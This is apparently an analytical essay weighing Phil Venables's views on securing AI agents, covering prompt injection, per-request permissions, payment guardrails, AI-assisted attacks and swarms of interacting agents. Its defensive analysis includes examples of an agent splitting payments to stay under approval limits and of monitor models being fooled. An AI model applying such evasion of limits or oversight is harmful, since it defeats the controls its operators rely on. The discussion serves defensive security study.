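Venables cites DORA, Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team, to explain which companies will cope with all this code. In his summary, a company that adds AI to a chaotic development process gets "chaos amplified", while one with controlled building and testing gets "productivity amplified". DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's strengths and dysfunctions. It draws on survey answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

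Many of the outcomes are opinions, such as respondents' ratings of their own and their teams' effectiveness. The delivery measures are more concrete. Throughput covers how often and how quickly teams release changes, and instability covers how many releases need urgent repairs or lead to unplanned releases. None of the ten outcomes that DORA relates to AI use counts vulnerabilities or breaches. The closest is a broad rating of product performance, which includes keeping information safe.

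On average, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput and higher instability. This average isn't evidence that well-run companies escaped the instability, as Venables's summary suggests they did. DORA's estimates also look modest, since its chart of standardised effects runs only from −0.05 to 0.20. Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't is getting harder, because few now work without it. TechTarget reports that adoption among respondents rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025.

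A case in the foreword fits half of Venables's claim. At Adidas, teams with loosely connected systems and fast feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams tied to slow central business software saw little or no benefit. Nothing in the account suggests that AI made the second group's work more chaotic. The case for controlling software production before adding AI is still sensible, but it rests more on engineering logic than on this survey.

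### How far the old principles carry over

Venables argues that AI risk is "not necessarily new from a first-principles perspective". His five areas support this view, since companies were managing all of them long before they had agents. The payment example also supports it, because most of the checks would work equally well on a careless clerk.

Prompt injection is the hardest case for his view. In its 2023 launch post, Google suggested adapting defences against SQL injection, such as cleaning and limiting the input. But the lasting fix for SQL injection is to separate commands from input, and Díaz and colleagues point out that current language models don't rigorously separate instructions from untrusted text. Engineers can train a model to resist attacks or have a second model look for them, but both methods can fail. One of Venables's main principles, removing a class of risk by design,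 therefore doesn't yet work inside the model, and companies have to use controls outside it to limit the damage.

Access control changes as well. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. This is true of employees too, but their jobs change slowly, while a general-purpose agent may write a poem one minute and reorganise files the next. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with each request, so that it can't delete files while writing a poem. If a model works out which permissions each request needs, the fixed rules outside the agent depend on another model's judgement.

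Least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs, still applies, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding what access an agent needs at a particular moment. Venables's assurance that with first principles "everything will be fine" is more confident than his own account of a control plane that nobody has finished designing.

### Endless inputs and a short list of actions

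disesdi, in *The Agentic Control Plane Is Fake*, an essay on Substack, argues that the design can't be finished at all. An agent can receive endless different inputs and respond in endless different ways, and every agent it communicates with multiplies the possibilities, so nobody can predict them or constrain them all. Once a company has restricted an agent enough to make it safe, disesdi continues, it has an ordinary automated workflow at a much higher price.

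The essay doesn't mention Venables, but his insistence on building limits into the resource itself is one reply to it. A cap of $20,000 a day holds no matter how many ways there are to persuade an agent to pay more. A payment has only a payee, an amount and a few other fields, and the payment system can check every one. Under the cap, the agent can still interpret a badly written invoice or ask the supplier about a discrepancy, so it doesn't become a fixed workflow. In one of disesdi's own examples, tenants message a property company about leaking sinks and broken lights in any words they like, and an agent passes each problem to the right repair firm. disesdi thinks older language software could do this job more cheaply and may be right, but the company can still limit an agent in the same way, to a list of approved firms.

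The objection is much stronger when the action is open-ended. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but it can't easily detect whether a paragraph gives away a secret. Díaz and colleagues concede that comprehensive rules are hard to write for a large range of actions, and that a rule may block legitimate actions or allow harmful ones in situations its writers didn't foresee. Venables's design is therefore more convincing for agents that make payments or change accounts than for those that mainly produce text or code.

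### Permitted steps towards a harmful end

Even in a payment system, limits on single actions can miss harm that builds up. If the manufacturer requires approval for payments above $5,000, an agent could send 20 payments of $4,900 and move $98,000 without approval. A limit on the daily total would stop that. A guardrail can also take earlier actions into account. One of Díaz and colleagues' rules stops an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

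Such rules work only if someone has foreseen the pattern, and a harmful purpose may not produce a recognizable one. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email, which could be sharing a helpful summary or stealing data. Similarly, if a dishonest manager creates a false purchase order with an approved supplier, the agent can pay $4,200 for goods that don't exist without breaking any limit.

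A second model could check whether the agent's plan looks harmful and may pick up context that a fixed rule would miss, but an attacker may fool it too. People could approve every payment instead, but at three minutes each, 2,000 payments a month would take 100 hours, and people who approve thousands of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. An old accounting control is probably more reliable for the false purchase order. The payment system blocks payment until the warehouse, which neither the manager nor the agent controls, has recorded a delivery. The emailed summary has no similar independent check.

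## AI-driven attackers and interacting agents, 2025 to 2026

The attacker in the payment example chose one manufacturer and forged an invoice for it. By mid-2026, Venables worried more about attackers who no longer have to choose a single target.

His view had changed a good deal in a year. In spring 2025 tl;dr sec summarised him as calling advanced use of AI by attackers overhyped. Attackers were mostly using it to make deepfakes and write better phishing emails, not to find new flaws or chain flaws into attacks. The best defences were phishing-resistant login and better business controls.

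In a February 2026 post, Venables urged organisations to "Re-Tool Everything for Speed". A few months later, he told Curiouser & Curiouser that attackers were using AI to industrialise their work and might soon launch 10 or 100 times as many attacks. He thought this was underreported, and it worried him more than the "tidal wave" of newly discovered flaws. He also pointed to the spread of fake workers, content and brands, which he thinks is driving a "quest for authenticity".

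### What AI could do by 2026

AI had meanwhile become much better at hacking. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) said that AI agents could rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers. One of its examples was Villager, a tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses a DeepSeek model to automate whole attacks. Heather Adkins, Venables's co-author on the Coalition for Secure AI announcement, had issued a public warning with Gadi Evron a month earlier, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*.

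Resilient Cyber's *Week of February 17, 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026. NCC Group's *Mythos* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, the accompanying scheme to pilot the model's use in defence.

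Venables called the "Mythos moment" a "bit of a false moment in time" because security specialists had watched these abilities grow for a year or so. That period began shortly after the interview in which he played down advanced attacks. Both statements can be true if models could already find flaws in 2025 but few attackers were using them that way. He would then have changed his mind mostly about how fast attackers adopt what models can do.

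Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, but the Cloud Security Alliance notes that only three warranted entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A participant in a discussion reported in Tapestry Networks' *Tapestry Tech Disruption Summary July 2026* (2026) dismissed a story that Mythos had broken into a company's website in ten minutes, since the model needs additional software and infrastructure to work. But attackers can build that software once and use it against thousands of companies.

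### Why most flaws went unused

Venables starts his argument from what he calls the security industry's "dirty secret", that attackers have never exploited most vulnerabilities. They had limited time and staff, so they left many weak organisations alone. He describes these as "targets of opportunity that have not actually been targeted".

AI makes attacks cheaper to attempt, so small companies that were once unprofitable to attack can become targets even if their defences are no worse than before. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 1% chance of earning the attacker $20,000, for an expected return of $200. If the attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth making. If an agent can do it for $50, the attacker gains $150 on average and has a reason to try every similar company.

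When each attempt takes little effort, an attacker inside a large company can also check more of its systems. If two of 1,000 systems are badly configured, an attacker who checks 50 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 500 raises the chance to 75%, and checking all 1,000 is certain to find both. Venables expects attackers to search relentlessly for "that one misconfigured system" and then launch further attacks from it.

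Executive Offense's *Security in a post-Mythos world*, a newsletter by another security practitioner, agrees that the bottleneck was always scale, not skill. But after breaking in, criminals still have to extort a victim or sell what they stole, and then launder the proceeds. Venables says AI will also let them scale "the monetization of those attacks", but he doesn't explain how. If laundering stays slow, attackers may use low-effort attempts to find richer victims before they bother with every small one. He also doesn't cite cases of criminals working through the many small companies they used to ignore, though this part of his forecast would affect the most organisations.

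### The same basics with fewer gaps

Venables has changed his recommendations much less than his view of the problem. He still recommends strong multi-factor authentication, least privilege, network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest) and binary authorization, which lets only approved programs run. An AI-assisted attacker still has to get past these controls. But companies can now tolerate fewer gaps in them, and Venables wants "much higher rates of consistency".

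Applying controls more consistently still helps against an attacker who checks every system and will find any single gap, because controls work in layers. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 systems lack a strong login and 1% sit on an undivided part of the network. If the gaps are unrelated, the company should expect 0.1 systems with both. Halving each rate cuts that to 0.025, a quarter as many. But the gaps are often related. A forgotten server, like the 3,000 Venables once described, probably lacks every control, which makes the inventory more valuable than another layer.

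Elze (2026) reaches a similar view from the attacking side in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*. He calls Mythos "legitimately impressive" at finding bugs but complains that half the industry has forgotten how organisations get compromised.

Faster attackers leave defenders less time to respond. If intruders reach 20 new systems an hour and a company needs ten hours to notice them and block them across its network, it loses 200 systems. If AI makes the intruders ten times faster, the company has to respond within one hour to keep the loss at 200. Companies also have to patch faster, but finding the flaw is rarely what holds them back. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) argues that finding flaws faster helps only defenders who can then fix them faster. The company that needed 18 months to change one encryption setting would gain little from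 learning about its flaws sooner.

Venables thinks AI can also help organisations that could never afford enough security staff, and on Curiouser & Curiouser he named companies that sell such help. Armadin continuously tests its customers' defences by attacking them with agents, Above Security looks for insider threats, and BreachRx manages incident response. He also mentioned ArmorCode, which helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. All four are investments of his firm, Ballistic, which profits if companies come to believe they can no longer hide from attackers. He disclosed the connection, and much of his advice concerns controls that companies can run without buying anything from these firms. His claim that agents provide "almost infinitely scalable" security deserves more suspicion because he gave no results from customers.

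### More code, and models that don't stay restricted

Venables forecast that AI-written code will have a lower density of vulnerabilities, though he prefaced this with "if you put me on the spot". He based the forecast on companies getting better at training and prompting models to write secure code and to use only approved libraries. Existing code may improve too. He told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that some organisations already use agents to rework old systems and reduce "technical debt", the accumulated problems left by past shortcuts, while others use the same tools to add to it.

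He has little faith in keeping the strongest models away from attackers. He says other models, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, also have Mythos's abilities, and he expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to acquire more of them over time. He adds that when people tried lesser models, those models also found many of the flaws Mythos had discovered.

That last point is weaker than the others. Finding a flaw again is much easier if someone has already narrowed the search to the right file, and Venables doesn't say how people ran those tests. His general argument doesn't depend on it, since even a large lead can be temporary. A temporary lead could still be useful, because if open models take a year to catch up, the companies with early access have a year to repair the software everyone else depends on. Venables is warning organisations that treat the restriction itself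 as protection, and for them the warning seems right.

### Risks from what people build next

Venables is also concerned about unintended second-order risks, which arise from what people build on a technology once it is widespread. When smartphones arrived in 2007 and 2008, security teams discussed the risks of the phones, but not social media platforms or gig work at the scale that phones later made possible, so they couldn't prepare for the problems those brought.

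Venables imagines billions or even trillions of agents competing and interacting, with different models and reward functions (the goals their training rewards). He called this "an evolutionary soup" on Silver Bullet and expects it to produce behaviour that nobody designed. This applies his old rule that complex systems break in unpredictable ways to a system with no single owner.

In early 2026, Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, was a small example of agents interacting. It registered more than 1.5 million agents in under a week, and they soon built a pornography site for robots and founded a religion around a giant lobster (Krebs on Security, 2026). They posted about 100,000 messages, roughly one for every 15 agents, so the great majority had posted nothing, and people may have prompted some of the strangest posts. Moltbook shows how quickly a developer can bring a huge number of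 agents together, but it provides little evidence of what they would do with money at stake.

Venables also has an intuition that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will emerge from interacting agents. He and the podcast's host, Gary McGraw, compared agents to ants and their network to an anthill, which does things no ant understands. Specialised agents could, for example, pass each task to whichever of them does it best, until the network can handle almost anything. Venables gave no argument that this is more likely than a single model reaching general intelligence. If he is right, testing each model separately before release would miss the abilities that matter most.

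### An agentic flash crash

His most specific forecast is of a "flash crash" in which a website posts a wrong price and a billion agents rush to buy. He borrows the term from finance. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9% before they recovered most of the loss, all in well under an hour. Venables told Silver Bullet that his version was "like 12 months away", if not sooner. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 156* (2026) announced the episode on 1 May 2026, so the 12 months run to about May 2027 and it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

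The prediction will also be hard to score, because bargain hunters have always rushed to pricing mistakes and automated tools already help them. A fair test would require agents belonging to many people to act on the same error without further instructions, before the seller could stop them. That would surely take fewer than a billion agents.

The forecast also doesn't fit well with his emphasis on differences between agents. A crash of this kind happens because agents behave alike, which is more likely if most of them run on a few companies' models. When the host of Curiouser & Curiouser raised that dependence, Venables was fairly relaxed, saying that most organisations he sees avoid relying on one model and many buy services that switch between models for them. Using several models protects a company if one supplier fails, but it doesn't stop a million shopping agents from recognising the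 same bargain.

Other writers have also had to work from imagined events. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines driverless cars blocking ambulances and small investors' agents chasing each other's trades until the authorities close every market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses invented scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system to classify the ways interacting agents could cause harm. Such work can show how a cascade might unfold, but it doesn't provide evidence of how often cascades would occur.

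### Controlling one company, nudging the rest

McGraw asked whether security for swarms of agents would come to resemble a biological immune system more than a set of rules. Venables has long liked the comparison. At Google Cloud, he and his colleagues used the term "digital immune system" for the kind of automatic defence network he described to SC Media in October 2025. He thinks such a network becomes necessary with trillions of agents. McGraw also asked how to prevent an autoimmune reaction, in which the defences attack the system they protect. Venables didn't address that in his answer, though such a network could block thousands of legitimate agents by mistake.

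He then said that "by definition, you can't control a complex system", only nudge it. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance to Curiouser & Curiouser that people who stick to first principles will be fine, because his principles are mostly about control through fixed limits, enforced permissions and making the same decision every time.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if they apply to different things. Suppose a shop lists a $1,000 laptop for $10 by mistake and 100,000 agents order one each. If the shop has to honour the orders, it loses $99 million. A rule in its ordering system that stops sales after 200 laptops until a person approves more would limit the loss to $198,000. The rule works whatever the agents' reasons for ordering, so the shop can write it without a theory of emergent behaviour.

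But the agents that the shop turned away may all go to a second shop, where a pricing agent responds to the sudden demand by raising prices. Other sellers' agents copy the increase. The market is then in chaos even though every company is within its own limits. Venables's comparison with high-frequency trading covers the circuit breakers inside each bank. Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers that halt trading across the whole market under rules agreed in advance, but online shops have nothing similar.

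Nudges would have to come from arrangements between organisations, such as a small charge for each request or a shared signal to pause. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes a framework for agents that work across organisations. Venables conceded on Curiouser & Curiouser that interacting agents will behave in ways companies' policies didn't predict, and that someone will need to manage and monitor this. His first principles cover how each company can limit its own losses, but not who should watch the market as a whole or have the power to stop it.
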